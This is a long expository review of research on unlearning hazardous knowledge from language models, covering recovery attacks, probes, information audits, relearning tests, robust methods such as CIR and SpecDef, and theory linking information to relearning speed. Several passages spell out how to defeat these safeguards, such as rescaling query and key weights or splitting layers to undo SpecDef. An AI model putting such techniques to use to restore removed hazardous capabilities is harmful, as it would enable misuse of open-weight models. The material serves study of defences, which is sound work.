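No certificate yet covers the removal of hazardous text from an ordinary large language model, so most evidence about removal comes from attacks. Researchers try to recover the knowledge from an unlearned model and measure how much returns.

If an attack recovers an answer that the attacker's material could not have supplied, the knowledge must have remained in the weights. Researchers can check whether the material supplied it by running the same attack on a control model that never learned the answer. A failed attack shows only that one procedure, with one set of training data and settings, did not recover the answer.

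Some attacks add no new information to the model, so any knowledge they recover must have remained in the unlearned weights. Quantisation, for example, rounds the weights to fewer digits, usually to save memory. Unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, because larger changes would damage other abilities, so rounding can turn the original and unlearned models into the same model.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three language models using quantisation, repeated sampling and altered prompts, and found the methods vulnerable to recovery. They used facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books rather than hazardous knowledge. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the text it should forget less likely, cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 72% on direct questions but by only 33% on questions that require ruling out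 alternatives. The latter questions may give away part of the answer, so some of the remaining accuracy may not come from memory.

### Probes that write out the answer

A probe introduces outside information, because someone has to train it on questions with known answers. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on WMDP's multiple-choice questions at each layer of a model treated with RMU, and the probes did poorly. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that this test is too easy, because a model passes if the probe fails to rank a few answer letters at one position in the text.

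A probe trained to predict the letter of a multiple-choice answer can perform at chance even when the model's activations still encode the answer. For example, if the answer is the name of an enzyme, the model also has to match that name to one of the listed options and represent the option's letter in the activations the probe reads. Unlearning can break this matching without removing the name, so a probe trained to output the name could still succeed.

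Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore used generative probes, which write out whole answers and serve as adversaries in PARS. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget set's questions and tested them on the other 20%. A generative probe chooses from the whole vocabulary at every position, and the network processes each word of the answer before the probe predicts the next. Its advantage does not come from greater flexibility at each step, because as they define it, it is also a linear map followed by a softmax.

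The results differed by benchmark and layer:

- **MUSE-News, copying articles.** The outputs of three unlearned models scored between 0.0 and 0.3, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. Probes still recovered a significant amount of the wording at several layers.
- **MUSE-News, answering questions.** For every unlearning method, probes at the final layers scored higher than the model's own output.
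- **TOFU.** Almost every method leaked more from its hidden layers than from its output.
- **WMDP biology, rewritten as open questions.** Three methods had output scores near zero, but probes recovered substantial hazardous content from their activations.

On WMDP, RMU seemed to have removed the most knowledge, with a multiple-choice accuracy of 31.2%, against 41.6% and 42.5% for two variants of preference optimisation. But it was substantially more vulnerable to the generative probes, so a developer who relied on multiple-choice accuracy would have chosen the more vulnerable method.

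It is unclear how much of what the probes recovered was already in the activations, because Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report the same probes on a model that never saw the forget set. TOFU has 20 questions about each invented author, so a random split would put about 16 of them in the probe's training data and 4 in its test data. A probe that learned an author's genre from one question could use it to answer another. The gap between probe and output results is good evidence that output tests miss something, but part of it may come from what the probes learned during their own training.

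A probe's failure to recover a fact is also weak evidence that the fact was removed. The probe covers one layer and one set of prompts, and the model may retrieve the fact only in response to different prompts.

### Information that survives and information that is lost

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the activations of the same model before and after unlearning. In their audit, S is whether a text belongs to the forget set. Let Z₀ be the text's representation in the original model and Z₁ its representation in the unlearned one. Partial information decomposition splits what the two reveal about S into four parts:

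I(S;Z₀,Z₁) = shared + only in Z₀ + only in Z₁ + synergy

Synergy is information that requires both representations, like a message that requires both the ciphertext and the key. Each representation alone provides

I(S;Z₀) = shared + only in Z₀

I(S;Z₁) = shared + only in Z₁

Goel and colleagues call the part found only in Z₀ unlearned knowledge, and the shared part residual knowledge.

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so the audit needs a separate definition of the shared information. It trains two probes, one on the original model's representation and one on the unlearned model's, to predict S while giving the same prediction for every text. The shared information is H(S) minus the probes' average cross-entropy. For example, suppose S is a fair bit, half of all texts are long, and both representations reveal a text's length. The original model's representation reveals S for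 every text, but the unlearned model's reveals it only for long ones. Both probes can then predict S correctly for long texts and give 50% for short ones. Their average cross-entropy is 0.5 bits, so unlearning has removed 0.5 bits and left 0.5 bits.

The audit gave these results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU:

| Method | Only in the original model | Shared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 bits | 0.41 bits | 0.63 bits |
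| Gradient difference | 0.35 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.67 bits |
| NPO | 0.48 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.74 bits |
| SimNPO | 0.67 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.81 bits |
| RMU | 0.81 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.89 bits |
| Retraining without the forget set | – | 0.002 bits | – |

Retraining provides the control that the generative probes lacked. Since it leaves almost no information about the forget set, the larger values for the other methods are convincing evidence that some remained.

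The values are rough. By the second equation, every row should have the same sum, I(S;Z₀), which depends only on the original model. The sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, a spread as large as many of the differences between methods. The ranking of the methods is more reliable, since it was the same for the Gemma and Qwen models.

A low value does not show that the information is gone, because the estimate comes from logistic regressions on the final hidden layer and is only a lower bound on the shared information. Goel and colleagues suggest that a value approaching zero could serve as a "robust certificate of unlearning", but a certificate would need an upper bound.

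S is also the wrong variable for measuring hazardous knowledge. A model may distinguish questions about a removed author from other questions without retaining any facts about that author, or it may retain a fact without any trace of which document it came from. This mismatch could explain why RMU does best in this audit but badly against generative probes on biology, although the two tests also used different models and data.

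The audit helps predict which models an attacker can restore unlearned knowledge to. Its measure of residual knowledge had correlations of 0.45 to 0.71 with the success of two attacks, which account for between a fifth and a half of the variation in attack success. The correlations for a standard test of whether a model has trained on a text were 0.24 to 0.51.

Goel and colleagues also use the two readers to decide when a deployed model should decline to answer. For RMU, this raised a forgetting score from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered general usefulness from 0.51 to 0.49. The check helps a company that keeps its weights private, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

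### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger designed an attack whose training data should not contain the answers it recovers. They chose facts that are practically independent, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest. The test works as follows:

1. Divide the facts into five groups of 157.
2. Apply unlearning to all five groups.
3. Train the unlearned model on four of the groups, 628 facts in total.
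4. Measure its accuracy on the fifth.

A model can't infer that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 from the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980, so training on the Pac-Man date can't reteach the other one. It can, however, reverse a general tendency to withhold dates, if unlearning produced one. Any answers in the fifth group that come back must therefore have still been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger used three collections of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: twentieth-century events and their years, MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little in common, and biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They cut the WMDP set from 3,260 questions to 785 by removing those that tested a skill or resembled other questions. They applied unlearning to plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, so that success would not depend on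 one format.

They tested RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) and training on random wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. Their measure of success was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy of the original model after the same training

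The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three collections. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the unlearned one would score at least 70%. The rate includes lucky guesses, so with four options, a model that knew nothing would still score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31% in this example. A score of 70% recovers 45 of the 55 percentage points by which the original model beat guessing.

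Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered much of the accuracy on historical dates. The need to preserve other knowledge therefore cannot fully explain why the information survived. The attack also worked on the RMU model that the WMDP researchers had released. Against RepNoise, which is meant to make harmful activations resemble noise, the attack required a wider search over training settings, but accuracy then rose as high as it did for the original model.

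#### Checking the test itself

A test for hidden knowledge should detect knowledge that researchers know is present. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the birthdays remained in the frozen layers. The retain set contained birthdays of other invented people, so unlearning had to suppress some birthdays and not others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

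A model that never learned the facts should also do no better than guessing on this test. After the same attack, a model never trained on the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the excess probably comes from reporting the best of many training settings on a small set of questions. Deeb and Roger ran this control only for the invented birthdays. For WMDP, the claim that the facts are independent depends on how well they filtered the questions.

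Even if a model recovered nothing under this test, the facts could still be in its weights. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case training on four groups would not expose the fifth.

#### Facts added by fine-tuning

Unlearning looked much better on invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added by ordinary fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, the control's 31.2% accuracy would correspond to a recovery rate of about 31%, so these two methods removed nearly everything that the test could detect.

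Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Pretraining has more opportunity to connect a fact with others, since the fact may appear in many documents and wordings. Their evidence comes from one dataset, and the result was sensitive to small errors in it. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates and the researchers replaced them, the attack no longer recovered most of the information for those two methods.

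In benchmarks such as TOFU, researchers first fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors and then try to make it forget them. A method that passes may be good at undoing recent fine-tuning but poor at removing virology that a model learned in pretraining.

### Relearning from the removed subject

An attacker who wants a capable model has no reason to avoid data that could reteach the knowledge. *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small amount of further training could bring back much of what a model had supposedly forgotten. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reversed unlearning by training on a few harmless examples and, separately, by removing from the activations a direction associated with refusing the forgotten material. Goel and colleagues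 used these same two attacks. Harmless examples contain no hazardous facts, so recovering knowledge by training on them is stronger evidence that the model still held it than recovering it by training on text about the removed subject.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared nine unlearned models with an undefended one. They used models published by earlier researchers, which avoids the risk of testing a poor copy of a method. They trained each model on WMDP biology questions at several training settings and tested it on 255 other questions. Each run stopped when accuracy passed 60%, the model's general ability to predict text collapsed, or a fixed budget ran out.

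All nine models passed 60%, each needing an average of between 20 and 66 training updates at its fastest setting. The table shows five of them, along with the undefended model and a model whose developers had filtered hazardous text out of its pretraining data.

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Updates needed to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 |
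| NPO | 28.2% | 40 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation | 27.5% | 43 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | 126 |

TAR trains a model to resist such attacks by simulating them. It seemed to work at the gentlest setting, where accuracy was only 31% when the budget ran out. Seven of the nine models stayed below 60% at that setting, so a study that tested only that setting could have called them resistant. In a separate test with harmful questions from BeaverTails, the dataset used in its original experiments, RepNoise also resisted the attack at the gentlest of five settings but failed at the other four.

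The filtered model also passed 60%, so reaching that score does not by itself prove that an unlearned model had kept its knowledge. The training questions may teach related biology or multiple-choice test tricks, and they also raised the undefended model's accuracy. The unlearned models needed about one-sixth to one-half as many updates as the filtered model, which is consistent with retained knowledge. But the filtered model had a different architecture and starting score, which could also explain the difference in speed.

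For misuse risk, it hardly matters whether an attacker recovers old knowledge or teaches it to the model again. Relearning tests are therefore a better measure of how safe a model is to release than of how much information unlearning removed. They can also overstate removal, because, as Deeb and Roger note, a method designed to slow fine-tuning may look like removal even if the knowledge is still there.

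### Methods that resist better

Some recent unlearning methods are meant to survive further training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Fan, Jia and colleagues applied to unlearning in 2025, searches for the small weight changes that would most effectively reverse the unlearning, and trains the model so that the forget text stays unlikely even after those changes. An attacker can make larger changes, and two later tests found little benefit from SAM. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, adding SAM to NPO raised the number of updates needed to reverse the unlearning from 40 to 43. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' relearning test on news articles, the model copied almost as much with SAM as with plain NPO.

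#### Removing what facts have in common

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy. They found that an update to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Most of the change affects something the two sentences share, such as how the model processes the word "capital". Training on other capitals repairs the shared part, which also restores the fact about Paris.

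The way a network learns shows how this happens. Let a be the activations that enter a layer on the target text, and g the gradient at the layer's output. One step of training changes the layer's weight matrix by −ηgaᵀ, where η is the learning rate. On another text with activations a′, the layer's output then changes by

−ηg(a·a′)

Suppose a = c + s and a′ = c + s′, where c is common to both texts and the specific parts s and s′ are orthogonal to c and to each other. Then a·a′ = |c|², so an update that uses a also affects the other text whenever c is nonzero. An update that uses s instead affects only the target text, because s·a = |s|² and s·a′ = 0.

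CIR estimates the common part as the average activation and the principal components, the directions in which activations vary most across texts. It removes these directions from the activations and gradients before calculating each update. It suits rare facts, whose representations appear in few texts. Sondej and Yang expect it to work less well for tendencies such as deception, whose representations are often common, and the same may be true of broad scientific skills.

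In 50 unlearning runs, damage to general performance predicted how much of the unlearning an attacker could reverse. Unlearning that happened before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% generally survived further training, which usually reversed any later unlearning. The researchers therefore stopped CIR at a 0.1% rise. They allowed the earlier methods a 3% rise because those methods achieved almost nothing within the tighter limit.

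After an attack that retrained Llama-3.1-8B on other facts, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best earlier method on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because the earlier methods had hardly any lasting effect. Sondej and Yang also used small test sets of about 22 biology and 33 cybersecurity questions, a fifth of the 112 and 165 they had in total.

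#### A second group's results

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, retested CIR and added a method of their own, minor component unlearning (MCU). They found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the activations along the few directions with the most variance, called dominant components. Further training often reversed more than 90% of the change along these directions, and much less along the minor ones. A simplified model of training gives the share of a change that an attacker reverses after T updates:

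recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−kσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along a direction and k is a constant. If an attacker has reversed 99% of the change along one direction, the formula predicts a reversal of only 4.5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Reaching 99% there would take a hundred times as many updates, so the formula predicts slow recovery rather than permanent removal. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the training signal along minor directions averages out, so more updates would not help the attacker. Their analysis assumes that the attacker's data has the same dominant directions as the forget set.

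MCU removes the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, while CIR filters the resulting update. Both methods can be combined with different losses. One such loss, MLP breaking, pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts away from their original values. The table shows accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions. The attacker again trained on other facts from the forget set.

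| Method | MMLU | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

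The last result is only 6.6 percentage points above guessing, with almost no drop in MMLU accuracy, which is far better than anything in Deeb and Roger's experiments. A second group also found an advantage for CIR, at least with the loss that CIR's developers recommend. CIR helped much less with RMU's loss, and MCU without CIR hardly helped. On biology, adding CIR to RMU lowered accuracy after the attack only from 49.8% to 47.6%.

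Removing a few hundred tested facts is a much smaller task than removing knowledge of a whole hazardous field. Sondej and Yang estimate that full protection in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and the necessary training text would itself be dangerous to publish. Unlearning may also transfer poorly between languages. In their test of ordinary unlearning on an English sentence about Paris, the effect on the German version was 54% as strong as on the English, but only 16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese, so a developer might have to repeat the process in many languages.

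The attacks on CIR were long, but Sondej and Yang describe a single recipe for the main experiments. RepNoise and TAR resisted attacks under some recipes and failed under others. Rosati and colleagues left CIR out of their comparison because no trained model was publicly available, so it has not yet been tested across the range of settings that defeated the other nine methods.

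## Why missing information does not guarantee slow relearning

A failed attack rules out only the settings that the researchers tried, so a developer who wants a promise about every attack needs a proof. A natural argument for such a proof starts from the information that unlearning removes:

1. The information is absent from the released model.
2. An attacker must therefore supply it.
3. Supplying it takes many training updates.
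4. So the model resists tampering.

RepNoise and its theorem, which Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, rely on this argument. In October 2026, a different team, again with Rosati as lead author, proved that the argument fails. Even when an attacker has to supply the missing information, one update can be enough.

### Recovery time

The number of updates depends on how the attacker trains. An attack A specifies which weights the attacker changes, the learning rate, how the attacker samples data and which optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) they use. Let L be the loss on the attacker's data and θ_t the weights after t updates. The recovery time is

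τ(θ;A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε

where E averages over the randomness in the attack and ε is the loss at which the attacker has succeeded. If the loss never falls that far, the recovery time is infinite. Experiments often use an accuracy threshold instead, such as 60% on the WMDP biology questions.

A certificate of tamper resistance turns a measurement of the released model into a minimum recovery time:

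B(measurement) ≤ τ(θ;A) for every attack A in a stated class

Here the measurement is mutual information. A useful certificate might guarantee that a model with zero mutual information withstands at least 10,000 updates. A guarantee of only one update is useless, because an attacker who has not yet succeeded always needs at least one more.

### Recovery in one update

Rosati and colleagues give a counterexample with a single weight. Let the input X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the harmful variable S equal X. The model computes

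Z = aX

and predicts S perfectly when a = 1. The developer releases it with a = 0. Z is then 0 for every input, so I(S;Z) = 0 and no reader of Z can do better than guess.

The attacker trains on squared error. Since X² = 1, the loss on every example is ½(a − 1)². Its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one update with a learning rate of 1 moves a from 0 to 1 and the loss to zero. Therefore, when the information is zero, any certificate that covers this model and this attack can guarantee at most that relearning takes one update.

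The result does not depend on a specially chosen learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the loss takes 22 updates to fall to 0.005, but the first update gives Z = 0.1X. The sign of Z then always determines S, so that single update raises the mutual information from 0 to 1 bit.

The attacker's example supplies a single bit of information, by showing that the output should match the input rather than its opposite. The input provides the rest. Similarly, a language model could work out most of an answer from ordinary biology and lack only the last connection to its output.

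Removing the information from the weights as well does not slow relearning. Suppose the model has a second weight, v, for a harmless task, and the developer trains only v, on safe data. The released weights are then independent of the harmful data, but the attacker needs only one update to a. The harmless predictor keeps working.

#### Arbitrary facts

A model can also learn arbitrary facts, such as dates, in one update, even though the input does not reveal the answer as it does in this example. Suppose the model represents each question i by a unit vector φᵢ, orthogonal to the vectors for all other questions, and answers with Wφᵢ. If the developer releases it with W = 0, the weights are independent of every answer, which meets even the strict definition of removal that Deeb and Roger use.

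An attacker who knows the answers yᵢ trains on all of them together, adding up the squared errors. One update with a learning rate of 1 gives

W = Σ yᵢφᵢᵀ

and Wφⱼ = yⱼ for every question j. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the model can learn 4,096 facts this way. The attacker gains no fact that they did not already have, but the model learns all of them at once.

The argument therefore mistakenly equates the amount of missing information with the number of updates needed to relearn it. The twenty decisive facts in the earlier example amount to 200 bits, or 25 bytes, and a single update can change billions of weights.

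Real networks learn far less efficiently. Rosati and colleagues trained Pythia-14M, a very small language model, to memorise 128 random pairs of items and tokens. This took between 865 and 1,825 updates, depending on the starting weights. All the starting models computed the same function, so the information in their outputs cannot explain why some took twice as long as others.

### Equal functions, unequal speeds

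A model with two weights shows where such differences come from. Let

Z = abX

with S = X as before, so that the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Both releases in the table have zero information about S:

| Released weights (a, b) | Output | Weights after one update at a learning rate of 1 | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 update |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | Infinite |

The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. At (0, 1), a has a large gradient and moves straight to 1. At (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. A developer who trains the model to make its output as small as possible could end up with either release, because both achieve the minimum.

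Requiring every layer's output to be independent of S would not rule out the fast release. If the network first computes aX and then multiplies the result by b, both layers output 0 at (a, b) = (0, 1).

The slow release is not secure either. If an attacker adds 0.01 to each weight before training, seven updates at a learning rate of 1 bring ab to 0.96. Recovery takes infinitely long only if the attacker starts training from the exact weights they downloaded.

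#### Rescaling the weights

The models (0, 1) and (0, 10) both output 0 for every input. With a learning rate of 0.01, one update from (0, 1) raises ab to 0.01, but one update from (0, 10) raises it to 1, the correct value. The larger b makes the gradient for a ten times as large, and it also makes any change in a affect the output ten times as much.

Language models allow the same change. Their attention layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys to decide which earlier tokens matter. Multiplying all the query weights by 32 and dividing all the key weights by 32 leaves these products, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, however, the key weights then train as if their learning rate were 1,024 (32²) times higher, and the query weights as if theirs were 1,024 times lower. The effect is different for other optimisers and has to be calculated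 separately.

Rescaling does not change the mutual information, because the representation that predicts S is the same and anyone can reverse the rescaling. An information-based certificate must therefore give every rescaled version the same minimum recovery time. To be true for all of them, it has to be true for the fastest:

B(information) ≤ the shortest recovery time of any version

Despite this limit, a certificate could still be useful if every version of a model relearned slowly. In the single-weight model, however, some versions relearn quickly even at zero information. The fastest version matters in practice because an attacker can rescale a downloaded model in one pass over the query and key weights, without data or training.

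#### A test at exactly zero information

Rosati and colleagues also built a case with zero information on top of a real language model, Pythia-160M. They froze the model and attached a small classifier that sorts news stories from the AG News dataset into four topics. The classifier computes

z = A(sBh)

where h is the model's final activation, B is a matrix from earlier training and s is a scale that the researchers chose. They released each version with A = 0, so z contained no information about the topic, and the outputs were identical at every scale. The attack trained only A, always with a learning rate of 0.1.

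| Scale s | Median updates to reach 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 6 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.0625 | 31 |
| 0.03 | 136 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 or less | More than 500 |

Changing the scale s has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by s². At s = 0.02, an attacker who raises the learning rate 2,500-fold gets exactly the same training run as at s = 1. Researchers who tested only s = 0.01 at the original learning rate might therefore have wrongly concluded that the model was resistant. Only s = 0 stops the attack at every learning rate, because A then has no gradient.

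The experiment removed the topic only from the classifier's representation. The frozen model's activations still contained it, which is why such a small classifier could recover so quickly.

### Training order

Information can also stay the same while the starting loss changes. For example, a model could have one weight θ, which is also its output. Training starts from θ = 0 and runs for 100 updates. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update moves θ a tenth of the way towards the label of one example. One harmful example has the label S, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the 99 harmless examples have the label 0.

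If the harmful example comes last, training ends at θ = 0.1S. If it comes first, the 99 later updates each shrink its effect by a tenth:

θ = 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ × S ≈ 0.000003S

The sign of θ reveals S exactly in both cases, so the weights contain the full 1 bit of information about the label. A developer who looked only at the size of the output would probably conclude that the second model no longer contained that information.

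The recovery times differ only slightly. Suppose the attacker trains on the harmful example until θ is within 0.1 of the label. At a learning rate of 0.1, this takes 21 updates if the example came last in the original training and 22 if it came first. At a learning rate of 0.001, it takes 2,197 and 2,302 updates, a difference of about 5%. This counterexample proves that equal information does not imply equal recovery time, but it gives no reason to expect a large difference.

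Rosati and colleagues looked for the effect in Pythia-160M by inserting a fixed block of target-task training at different points in a longer run on ordinary text. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. For news classification, most of the drop in recovery time came near the end of the run. The drop was smaller for a text-generation task. They did not measure the information in the weights, so the experiment supports the claim that training order affects recovery speed, but not the claim that information stayed equal.

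### The BERT test

The next test used an unlearned model rather than a constructed example. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a two-layer language model, on the four AG News topics, then tried to remove its ability to tell world news from business news. Their method pushed the model's activations on world and business stories towards its activations on randomly chosen sports and technology stories, while ordinary training preserved accuracy on sports and technology.

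The removal seemed to work. Accuracy on the two target topics fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Simple probes extracted between 0.17 and 0.26 bits about the topic from the model's layers, down from more than 0.6 and similar to the figure of about 0.20 bits for a network with random weights.

The researchers next trained each model on the target topics until it reached 75% accuracy and a low enough loss. They tried three learning rates and reported the fastest recovery.

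| Model | Updates needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Random weights | More than 1,000 |
| Unlearned model, average of three seeds | 252 |
| Unlearned model, seed 0 | 280 |
| The same seed-0 model with queries and keys rescaled by 32 | 25 |
| Pretrained model that skipped the news training | 75 |

Rescaling cut the recovery time from 280 updates to 25 without changing the model's function. The comparison used a single seed, so the size of the reduction could differ considerably in other runs. Both models also recovered fastest at the highest of the three learning rates tested, and an even higher rate might have narrowed the gap. The exact size of the gap matters less for the theory, because two versions of the same function reveal the same information, so any difference in their recovery times must have another cause.

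The other rows also fit poorly with the idea that the amount of remaining information determines relearning speed. Probes found about as little information in the random network as in the unlearned model, but the random network took at least four times as long to recover. The pretrained model that skipped the news training took less than a third as long as the unlearned model, even though it had never learned the task in this experiment. It was also much worse at the two retained topics, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, its general knowledge of language was apparently enough to learn the topics quickly.

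Rosati and colleagues found that rescaling can also change the result when they compare a model trained on filtered data with an unfiltered one.

### Slow relearning with the information intact

Conversely, slow relearning does not prove that the information is gone. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar. The grammar has four levels, and at each level a symbol can expand in six ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six expansions.

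The models soon stopped producing the other expansions, but they still recognised them in their input, and probes could identify the underlying symbols almost perfectly until the fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more updates. Luo and colleagues then took copies from different points in the fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar. Relearning took longer the longer the fine-tuning had lasted, even while the probes were still almost perfectly accurate. Part of the relearning consisted of reversing a suppression that had kept getting stronger during fine-tuning.

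At the lowest level of the grammar, the fine-tuned models always needed more updates to relearn the rules than a network with random weights needed to learn them. A developer who used random weights as the standard for complete removal would wrongly conclude that these rules were gone.

The three higher levels behaved more as expected. While the representations survived, the models relearned the rules at these levels much faster than a new network learned them. After the representations had decayed, only the top level kept an advantage. The retraining experiment used one seed, but it suggests that real loss of information can slow an attacker, even though recovery time does not reliably measure that loss.

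Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use relearning speed both as a measure of the forget set's remaining influence and as a guide for unlearning. Their delay is the model's loss above the lowest possible loss, added up over the course of relearning. For convex losses and gradient descent with a particular learning rate, they prove that

0 ≤ delay ≤ (λ₁/λ_d)(L(θ) − L*)

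where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at the released weights, and L* is the lowest possible loss. Their method tries to raise the upper limit by increasing the loss on the forget set and by adding noise and weight decay. But an upper limit says only how long relearning can take at most. The minimum that the theorem guarantees is zero.

### Controlling the speed directly

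If information does not determine recovery time, a developer could try to control the speed of relearning directly. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues introduced a method for this called SpecDef (spectral deformation), which uses the same freedom to rescale weights, but to the defender's advantage.

SpecDef makes the loss extremely steep in a few directions. Consider the loss

½x² + 5,000y²

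With a learning rate above 0.0002, every update overshoots in y by more than the last, and training diverges. Just below that rate, x shrinks by 0.02% per update and takes about 11,500 updates to fall to a tenth of its starting value. Without the steep y direction, a learning rate of 1 would solve the problem in one update.

SpecDef edits a model as follows:

1. Choose a few layers, five in most of the experiments.
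2. Split each layer's weight matrix into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value.
3. Multiply the largest singular values by a factor α, for example 10,000.
4. Add a new layer that divides the same directions by α.

The added layer cancels the change, so the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. Editing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion weights, takes less than 15 seconds.

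#### What SpecDef proves

The main theorem gives a lower bound on curvature:

largest curvature ≥ largest singular value of a layer × factors from the rest of the network

Raising the singular value therefore raises the bound, unless the other factors are close to zero. This can happen when the strongest directions of neighbouring layers do not line up, so the developer may have to edit several layers.

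The step from curvature to recovery time is less secure. Rosati and colleagues use standard formulas for gradient methods, in which the number of updates grows with the steepness of the loss. These formulas give a number of updates sufficient for every function of a given steepness, but a particular model may need fewer. The theorem therefore proves that the loss becomes steep, but not that every attack must take some minimum time to recover the knowledge.

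In the experiments, a large enough α stopped ordinary fine-tuning from restoring the knowledge. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already been through unlearning. Without SpecDef, relearning raised the model's accuracy on WMDP biology above 60% within 26 to 120 updates, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, all 15 runs across five learning rates wrecked the model's general ability to predict text within a few dozen updates, and accuracy stayed near chance. They count this collapse as a successful defence because an attacker wants a working model. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on general benchmarks by at most one percentage point.

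A factor that is too small can help the attacker, because steeper directions also produce larger gradients. On GPT-OSS-20B, an attack at the lowest learning rate needed 580 updates to reach its target score. With α = 1,000, the attack needed only 16, although at least one run also damaged the model.

SpecDef also slows training on harmless data. In the RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues listed trainability on harmless tasks as one of four requirements for a defence. Many people download open-weight models to adapt them. A company could still use SpecDef to prevent accidental damage to a model's safeguards if it did not expect anyone to fine-tune that model.

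#### How an attacker can undo it

An attacker who recognises the added layer can multiply it into its neighbour and get the original weights back. A developer might disguise the edit, but Rosati and colleagues prove that a more general attack would still work. Let M be the largest singular value in a network with n layers. By adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, the attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

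M^(1/k)

without changing the model's function. For example, the attacker can split a layer that multiplies one direction by 1,000,000 into three layers that each multiply it by 100. The model's size grows linearly with k, while the k that the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M.

The researchers tested this on the unlearned Llama model after editing one layer. The table shows how many updates the attacker then needed to pass 60% on WMDP biology:

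| Layers the attacker added | α = 100,000 | α = 1,000,000 | α = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model collapsed | Model collapsed | Model collapsed |
| 1 | 130 | Model collapsed | Model collapsed |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | Model collapsed |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Without SpecDef, the same attack took 80 updates, so three added layers removed the whole benefit even at the largest α.

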